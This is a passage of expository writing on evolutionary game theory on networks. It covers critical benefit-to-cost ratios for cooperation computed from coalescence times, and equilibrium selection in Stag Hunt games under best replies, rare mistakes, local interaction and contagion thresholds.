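If a single mutant is equally likely to appear anywhere, τᵢⱼ is also the expected time that i and j spend with different strategies before one strategy takes over. Coalescence times therefore measure how strongly users of the same strategy cluster.

Let tₙ be the average coalescence time between the two ends of a random walk of n steps, where the chance of starting at an individual is proportional to its degree. A cooperator competes for vacant places with individuals two steps away, since they are the other neighbours of whoever has died. Compared with such a competitor, it pays the cost c for an additional time t₂. The competitor's own neighbours are three steps from the cooperator, so the cooperator receives the benefit b for an additional time t₃ − t₁. Selection favours cooperation if b(t₃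 − t₁) > ct₂. If t₃ is larger than t₁, the critical ratio is

(b/c)* = t₂/(t₃ − t₁).

### Four individuals in a row

The smallest network on which this ratio is positive is a row of four individuals, 1–2–3–4. Individuals 1 and 2 have met after one step if walker 1 moves, because it can only go to 2. If walker 2 moves instead, it goes to 1 or 3 with equal probability. Hence τ₁₂ = 1 + τ₁₃/4. The other equations are

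- τ₂₃ = 1 + τ₁₃/2
- τ₁₄ = 1 + τ₁₃
- τ₁₃ = 1 + τ₂₃/2 + τ₁₂/4 + τ₁₄/4

By symmetry, τ₃₄ = τ₁₂ and τ₂₄ = τ₁₃. The solution is τ₁₃ = 32/7, τ₁₂ = 15/7, τ₂₃ = 23/7 and τ₁₄ = 39/7. Averaging over walks of one, two and three steps gives t₁ = 53/21, t₂ = 32/21 and t₃ = 61/21, so

(b/c)* = 32/(61 − 53) = 4.

For selection to favour cooperation, the benefit b must be more than four times the cost c, although the four individuals have only 1.5 neighbours on average. A cooperator's fixation probability is about 1/4 + w(b − 4c)/21, where w is the strength of selection.

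In the row of four under weak selection, adding a constant to payoffs has no effect if payoffs are averaged, but it does if they are summed. Suppose that payoffs are summed and everyone receives only β per neighbour. When individual 2 dies, individual 3, who has two neighbours, is slightly more likely to fill the place than individual 1, who has one. Without selection, a mutant takes over with probability 1/6 if it starts at an end of the row and 1/3 if it starts in either middle position. The constant lowers the first probability by about wβ/18 and raises the second by the same amount.

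If a mutant is equally likely to appear in any of the four places, these changes cancel. The equations of Allen and colleagues imply the same for every network, so under weak selection adding the constant does not change the critical ratio, even if payoffs are summed. This result does not apply to the simulations of Luthi and colleagues, where selection is strong and individuals copy only neighbours who earn more.

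### Which networks favour cooperation

In a star, no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation. A random walk alternates between the hub and the outer individuals, so from any starting point, walks of one and three steps have the same distribution of end points, and t₃ = t₁. But if a single link joins the hubs of two large stars, the critical ratio is 5/2. If the hubs of many large stars are all linked to each other, it falls to 3/2, which is less than the average degree of 2.

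These cases are exceptional. Allen and colleagues calculated the ratio for 1.3 million random networks with 100 to 150 individuals. It was positive in 71% of them, and every positive ratio was above the network's average degree. A negative ratio means that selection can favour spite but not cooperation. Even networks with the same list of degrees can have different ratios, so Ohtsuki and Nowak's conjecture that the average degree can replace k is at best an approximation.

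Cooperation does best when individuals have strong ties to particular partners. Suppose i chooses a neighbour at random, and that neighbour then chooses one of its own neighbours at random. Let pᵢ be the probability that the second choice is i. In many large networks, the critical ratio is approximately 1 divided by a weighted average of the pᵢ. When everyone has k neighbours, each pᵢ is 1/k, which gives the rule b/c > k. If everyone has one partner who matters far more than all other neighbours, each pᵢ is close to 1, and almost any cooperation that produces a net benefit can spread.

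The critical ratio shows where selection begins to favour cooperation, but not how strongly it does so. The fixation probability is 1/N + w(b(t₃ − t₁) − ct₂)/(2N), so two networks with the same critical ratio can differ in how much selection raises this probability. For this reason, *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) warns against ranking networks by their critical ratios alone.

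### Computing the times

A network of N individuals has N(N − 1)/2 unknown coalescence times, or about half a million for N = 1,000. Solving the equations by ordinary elimination takes a number of operations proportional to N⁶. Approximate methods that exploit the small number of links are much faster. Using one of these on a 2011 laptop, Allen and colleagues solved the equations in 12 seconds for 1,000 individuals with four neighbours on average, and in two minutes for 2,000. For 5,253 people in the Framingham Heart Study, linked as relatives, friends or coworkers, the calculation took 3.5 hours on a computing cluster. The critical ratio was 7.96, compared with an average degree of 6.5. A smaller network of physicists who had written papers together took 23 hours, probably because small numerical errors have a large effect on its equations.

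Simulations can handle much larger populations. Wang and colleagues note that a laptop can easily simulate 160,000 individuals on a lattice. But each simulation covers only one set of payoffs, while solving the equations once gives the critical ratio. In simulations by Allen and colleagues with 100 individuals, the formula was still accurate when cooperating reduced fitness by 2.5%.

### Other games and other starting states

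The same ratio decides which of two strategies selection favours in any two-player game. Let A users earn a from A and b from B, and let B users earn c and d. Under weak selection, a single A mutant is more likely to take over than a single B mutant if

σa + b > c + σd, where σ = ((b/c)* + 1)/((b/c)* − 1).

In the Stag Hunt with payoffs 3, 0, 2 and 2, stag hunting is favoured when σ > 2, which means that the critical ratio b/c of benefit to cost in the donation game is positive and below 3. Two large stars joined at their hubs therefore favour stag hunting, while the row of four favours hare hunting, although all hunting stag and all hunting hare are both strict Nash equilibria.

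*Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to games in which each interaction can switch between different payoff matrices. For general payoffs, its condition also contains the time until three lineages meet, so the number of unknowns grows with N³. If a Snowdrift game sometimes replaces the donation game, the critical ratio of a star becomes finite. When ten individuals are all linked to each other, cooperation becomes possible if fewer than about 84% of the games are donation games.

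*Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (2026) gives the fixation probability for any initial arrangement of cooperators, not just for a single randomly placed mutant. Without selection, this probability equals the cooperators' combined share of reproductive value, a measure of how much each position contributes to the future population. The correction for weak selection again depends on coalescence times, but the critical ratio depends on where the first cooperators are as well as on the network.

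## Local best replies and rare mistakes: which Nash equilibrium is played

Adding a constant to every payoff can change who copies whom on an irregular network, but it does not change anyone's best reply. Individuals who know the payoff matrix can revise by choosing the strategy that would earn the most against their neighbours' current strategies. Even adding a different constant to each column does not affect this choice, because the total added depends only on what the neighbours do. Payoff invariance therefore holds for best replies on every network and in populations of every size.

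### Rest points and Nash equilibria

The N individuals on a network play one large game. Each chooses a single strategy to use against all neighbours and receives the sum of the payoffs from those interactions. An arrangement of strategies is a Nash equilibrium of this game if no individual could raise their total payoff by switching alone. Miękisz calls such an arrangement a Nash configuration.

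Suppose individuals switch strategies only if this strictly raises their total payoff. At a Nash equilibrium nobody switches, and in any other arrangement somebody can gain by switching and does so when their turn comes. The rest points are therefore exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the N-player game. If indifferent individuals sometimes switch too, only the strict equilibria are rest points.

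In the Prisoner's Dilemma, everyone who revises by best reply defects. Universal defection is therefore the only rest point on any network. This includes the ring, where blocks of cooperators froze in place when individuals copied their best neighbour, and the networks where cooperators take over under death-birth updating. Local interaction alone does not protect cooperators, so the frozen blocks must depend on copying.

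### A quantity that rises with every switch

In games with several equilibria, the outcome is less obvious. Take a Stag Hunt in which a hare is worth 3 and a share in a stag is worth 5:

| Payoff to | against Hare | against Stag |
|---|---|---|
| Hare | 3 | 3 |
| Stag | 0 | 5 |

Hunting hares is a best reply when at least 40% of a player's opponents do it, although everyone would be better off if all hunted stag.

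On a network, an individual with h hare-hunting and s stag-hunting neighbours earns 3(h + s) from hares and 5s from stag. Switching from stag to hares therefore changes its total by 3h − 2s. Now consider

Φ = 3 × (number of hare–hare links) + 2 × (number of stag–stag links).

The same switch creates h hare–hare links and destroys s stag–stag links, so Φ also changes by 3h − 2s. Every switch that benefits the person who makes it raises Φ by the amount that person gains. There are only finitely many arrangements, so if individuals revise one at a time and switch only for a strict gain, the population must end up at a Nash equilibrium.

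This argument works for every symmetric game with two strategies, because subtracting a constant from each column of the payoff matrix can make the off-diagonal payoffs zero without changing any best reply. It can fail with three strategies. For example, two linked individuals who play rock-paper-scissors never stop switching strategies, because at least one of them can always do better.

Whether play settles on an equilibrium also depends on when players revise their strategies. Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, describes a line of players in a coordination game (a game like the Stag Hunt, in which both uniform states are strict equilibria), where neighbours use different strategies. If everyone revises at once, they all switch, and they all switch back in the next round. According to Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, such cycles eventually break down if chance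 sometimes keeps a player from revising.

### Two conventions side by side

When players on a ring each play the Stag Hunt with their two neighbours, the only equilibria are the two in which everyone hunts stag or everyone hunts hares. A stag hunter next to a hare hunter earns at most 5 and would earn 6 by hunting hares, so no boundary between the two groups can last.

On a square lattice with four neighbours, boundaries between stag hunters and hare hunters can last. Hunting hares is the best reply for anyone with at least two hare-hunting neighbours (12 against at most 10), and hunting stag is the best reply for everyone else (at least 15 against 12). Suppose a 10 × 10 lattice has its opposite edges joined, and everyone in a band of one to eight adjacent rows hunts hares while everyone else hunts stag. Each hare hunter has at least two hare-hunting neighbours and each stag hunter has at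 most one, so all eight arrangements are strict Nash equilibria, with 10%, 20% and so on up to 80% hare hunters. A two-by-two block of hare hunters among stag hunters is also an equilibrium, with 4% hare hunters.

The two-player game has symmetric equilibria only at 0%, 40% and 100% hare hunters. The band of four rows also has 40% hare hunters, but it differs from the mixed equilibrium because nobody in it is indifferent. An equilibrium of the network game requires only that at least 40% of each hare hunter's neighbours hunt hare and at least 60% of each stag hunter's neighbours hunt stag. Morris calls a group p-cohesive if at least a share p of each member's neighbours belong to the group.

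### Counting mistakes

With several strict equilibria, best replies alone leave the outcome to the starting state. In 1993, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, as well as Peyton Young, studied what happens if players also make rare mistakes. Suppose that in each round every player chooses the wrong strategy with a small probability ε. No state is then permanently at rest, because enough simultaneous mistakes can turn any state into any other. (Without recurrent mutation, by contrast, a finite population stays uniform after fixation.)

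In the long run, the population spends a definite fraction of its time in each state, wherever it starts. A state is stochastically stable if this fraction does not shrink to zero as ε goes to zero. Miękisz credits the concept to a 1990 paper by Dean Foster and Young.

We find the stochastically stable state by counting mistakes. Weidenholzer considers 101 players who each play everyone else, in a game with the same 40% threshold. If everyone hunts stag, 40 mistakes can tip the population towards hares, because the remaining stag hunters then have 40 hare hunters among their 100 opponents. If everyone hunts hares, 60 mistakes are needed to tip it back. For small ε, the probabilities of these two changes are roughly proportional to ε⁴⁰ and ε⁶⁰.

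Over a long period, the population must switch equally often in each direction. The time spent at all-stag multiplied by ε⁴⁰ therefore roughly equals the time spent at all-hare multiplied by ε⁶⁰, so the population spends about ε²⁰ times as long at all-stag as at all-hare. This ratio goes to zero as ε does, so only all-hare is stochastically stable.

The counting argument favours the strategy that can be a best reply when less than half of the players use it. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten call this strategy risk-dominant. It earns more on average against an opponent who is equally likely to play either strategy. In this case hare earns 3 and stag earns 2.5, so the long-run outcome can be the equilibrium that is worse for everyone.

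In the original model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob, players adopt the strategy that currently earns more on average. This is closer to imitation than to a best reply, but Weidenholzer notes that it leads to qualitatively the same results. In Young's original model, players have distinct roles, such as buyer and seller. In each round, one player from each role chooses a best reply to an incomplete sample of recent play.

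### From 10⁵² rounds to about a hundred

Stochastic stability describes what happens eventually, which can be far too late to matter. If everyone revises in every round and errs 1% of the time, the chance that at least 40 of 101 players err in the same round is about 1 in 10⁵². So a well-mixed population that starts out hunting stag will in practice keep hunting stag. Ellison (1993) concludes in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* that history largely determines what large well-mixed populations do.

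Ellison found that local interaction can remove this delay. Suppose the 101 players are on a ring, each with two neighbours, and two adjacent stag hunters switch to hares by mistake. Each now has a hare-hunting neighbour, so both keep hunting hares. The stag hunters on either side also have one, so they switch too. Without further mistakes, the block grows by two players per round and covers the ring in 50 rounds. With an error rate of 1%, some pair of neighbours makes this mistake together about once every 100 rounds.

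If players don't all revise at once, a single mistake can be enough, provided that a neighbour revises before the mistaken player does. Hare hunting spreads back if mistakes leave any two adjacent hare hunters on the ring, so preventing this takes at least 51 mistakes among 101 players.

If each player has k neighbours, k/2 on either side, then k/2 adjacent mistakes can start the spread. Weidenholzer gives a waiting time proportional to 1/ε^(k/2) for small ε, regardless of the size of the ring. In the well-mixed population, the exponent is about 40% of the population size.

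The square lattice is an intermediate case, because blocks of hare hunters do not grow by best replies alone. Two mistakes at diagonally adjacent positions can create a two-by-two block, since the two players who complete the square then have two hare-hunting neighbours each. The block stays the same until a player beside it errs, which gives another player along that side a second hare-hunting neighbour. A series of single mistakes can therefore extend the block until hare hunting takes over. Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction*, shows that change is generally faster when it can happen in small steps between rest states. The waiting time on the lattice is proportional to 1/ε², whatever the lattice's size. Leaving universal hare hunting takes at least ten mistakes on a 10 × 10 lattice.

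So the equilibria with two conventions can last a long time between mistakes, but they are not stochastically stable on this lattice. *Building Stable Conventions* reports that under best replies with uniform mistakes, the state in which everyone plays the risk-dominant strategy is stochastically stable on every network.

### When mistakes are not all alike

Selection of the risk-dominant strategy depends on assuming that mistakes are equally likely in every state. James Bergin and Barton Lipman objected that people might experiment more when they are dissatisfied. Suppose players err with probability ε when everyone hunts hares, but only with probability ε² when everyone hunts stag. In Weidenholzer's example, the 40 mistakes that lead from stag to hares then have a probability proportional to ε⁸⁰, while the probability of the 60 mistakes that lead from hares to stag is still proportional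 to ε⁶⁰, so stag hunting becomes the stochastically stable state.

On the ring of 101, the same change in error rates does not reverse the outcome. Two adjacent mistakes now have a probability proportional to ε⁴, which is still far larger than ε⁵¹ when ε is small. If the ring is large enough, making mistakes rarer in one state by any fixed power of ε does not reverse the outcome.

Mistakes may instead be rarer when they lose more payoff. Lawrence Blume studied a rule under which one individual at a time revises and chooses hares over stag with odds of exp((3h − 2s)/K), where K is the amount of noise. The payoff difference 3h − 2s equals the change in Φ, so the probability of moving from one arrangement to another is exp(ΔΦ/K) times the probability of moving back. In the long run, each arrangement therefore occurs with a frequency proportional to exp(Φ/K).

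If the network has L links, Φ is 3L when everyone hunts hares and 2L when everyone hunts stag. On a connected network, every other arrangement gives Φ a value below 3L, so as K goes to zero the population spends nearly all its time hunting hares, whatever the network's shape. Multiplying all payoffs by a positive number has the same effect as dividing K by that number, so this rule preserves only part of payoff invariance.

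### A strategy nobody should use

Chongmin Kim and Kam-Chau Wong pointed out that adding a strictly dominated strategy can also reverse the outcome in a well-mixed population. Suppose players can also choose sabotage. A hare hunter who meets a saboteur loses 1,000, a stag hunter who meets one loses 500, and the saboteur loses 1,500 in every encounter. If one of 101 hare hunters tries sabotage by mistake, each of the others would get a total of −703 by hunting hare and −500 by hunting stag. They all switch to stag, and sabotage disappears in the next round. One mistake is now enough to move the population from all hare to all stag, while the return still takes about 40.

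On the ring, the saboteur affects only its two neighbours. They briefly switch to stag, but hare hunting spreads back from the rest of the ring. Weidenholzer concludes that in large populations, local interaction makes the selection of the risk-dominant strategy robust to dominated strategies and to different error rates.

However, we cannot use a local model to predict what a well-mixed population will do if there are more than two useful strategies. An example by Young, which Weidenholzer analyses on a ring, has these payoffs:

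| Payoff to | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Strategy 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Strategy 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Among 101 well-mixed players, leaving the state where everyone uses strategy 2 takes 40 mistakes, and reaching it from either of the other uniform states takes at most 38, so strategy 2 is stochastically stable. On a ring where each player has two neighbours, a single user of strategy 1 can start a takeover of a population that uses strategy 2, because a player with one neighbour using each of these strategies earns 13 from strategy 1 and 12 from strategy 2. A single user of strategy 2 can likewise start a takeover of a population that uses strategy 3. Leaving the state where everyone uses strategy 1 takes at least two mistakes, so strategy 1 is stochastically stable on the ring.

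### How far a best reply can spread

Morris asks on which networks a strategy can spread from a small group without any further mistakes. In his model, the population is infinite and everyone has a limited number of neighbours. Let q be the share of neighbours who must use a strategy before it becomes a best reply. The contagion threshold of a network is the largest q at which the strategy can spread from some finite group to the whole population. For hare hunting q is 0.4, which leads to these results:

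| Network | Contagion threshold | Can hare hunting spread to everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Line, 2 neighbours | 1/2 | yes |
| Square lattice, 4 neighbours | 1/4 | no |
| Square lattice, 8 neighbours | 3/8 | no |
| Square lattice, 24 neighbours | 5/12 | yes |
| Hierarchy, 1 superior and 2 subordinates each | 1/3 | no |

The threshold is never above 1/2, so only a risk-dominant strategy can spread this way (apart from exact ties). If q is above 1/2, each new user has more neighbours who already use the strategy than neighbours who don't, so each switch reduces the number of links between users and non-users. A finite starting group has finitely many such links, so the spread must stop.

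Cohesive groups prevent contagion at lower values of q. Suppose that everyone on one side of a straight line on the lattice with four neighbours hunts stag. Even those at the edge have three quarters of their neighbours on their own side, and they need only 60% to keep hunting stag. A finite group of hare hunters always leaves such a half-plane of stag hunters somewhere on the lattice, so it cannot convert everyone.

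The table also shows that larger neighbourhoods on a lattice make contagion easier. Morris proves more generally that the threshold is close to 1/2 if two conditions hold. The growth condition is that the number of players within n steps grows more slowly than exponentially. The uniformity condition is that, far from the starting group, all players have roughly the same share of neighbours closer to that group. The hierarchy fails the growth condition. The lattice with four neighbours fails the uniformity condition, because a group that spreads from one point forms a diamond, and players at its corners have fewer neighbours on the inside than players along its sides.

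When growth is slower than exponential, an equilibrium with two conventions exists whenever q lies between the contagion threshold and 1 minus the threshold. On the lattice with four neighbours, this range is 1/4 to 3/4, which includes the Stag Hunt above.

The threshold applies to finite starting groups. If users of a strategy appear at random throughout an infinite lattice, some will form larger clusters by chance. According to Morris, a result by In Ho Lee and Ákos Valentinyi suggests that on the lattice with four neighbours, a risk-dominant strategy would then always spread, however small its initial share.

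### When the better equilibrium wins

Mistakes can also favour the efficient equilibrium, in which everyone earns the most. In Robson and Vega-Redondo's (1996) *Efficient equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching*, players meet only one random opponent in each round. They then compare the average payoffs the two strategies actually earned, instead of working out a best reply to the whole population.

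Suppose 100 players all hunt hare and two of them switch to stag by mistake. These two meet with probability 1/99, in which case they earn 5 each while everyone else earns 3. If all players then adopt the strategy with the higher average payoff, everyone switches to stag. Switching everyone from stag back to hare takes more mistakes. Hare hunters always earn 3, so enough stag hunters must fail to bring the stag average below 3. This takes at least 29 mistakes, even if every hare hunter meets a stag hunter. With 29, only 42 of the 71 remaining stag hunters succeed, for an average of 2.96. The efficient equilibrium, in which everyone hunts stag, is therefore stochastically stable.

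This result depends on players being willing to act on a lucky outcome. When only two of 100 players hunt stag, hunting hares is still the best reply for everyone.

Miękisz's *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players* shows that which equilibrium is played also depends on the size of the population. For example, if a hare is worth 4.9, a single hare hunter in a population of up to 50 brings the stag hunters' average below 4.9. One mistake can then end stag hunting, while restoring it takes two, so the risk-dominant strategy is selected again.

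The risk-dominant strategy also wins in very large populations if players revise one at a time and the mistake rate is low but fixed. With many pairs in each round, average payoffs are close to their expected values, and a lucky round changes at most one player's strategy. So stag hunting prevails if we fix the population size and let mistakes become rarer and rarer, but hare hunting prevails if we fix a low mistake rate and let the population grow.

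Players who choose best replies can also reach the efficient equilibrium if they are free to move. In a model by Jeffrey Ely that Weidenholzer describes, players can live on either of two islands and meet only those on their own. If everyone hunts hares on one island, a single player who moves to the empty island and hunts stag by mistake gives all the others a reason to follow. In a variant by Ahmed Anwar, each island has limited room. With a 40% threshold for hare hunting, large populations hunt hares on both islands if neither can hold 60% of all players. If each can hold more than 60% but not everyone, players on one island hunt stag and those on the other hunt hares.
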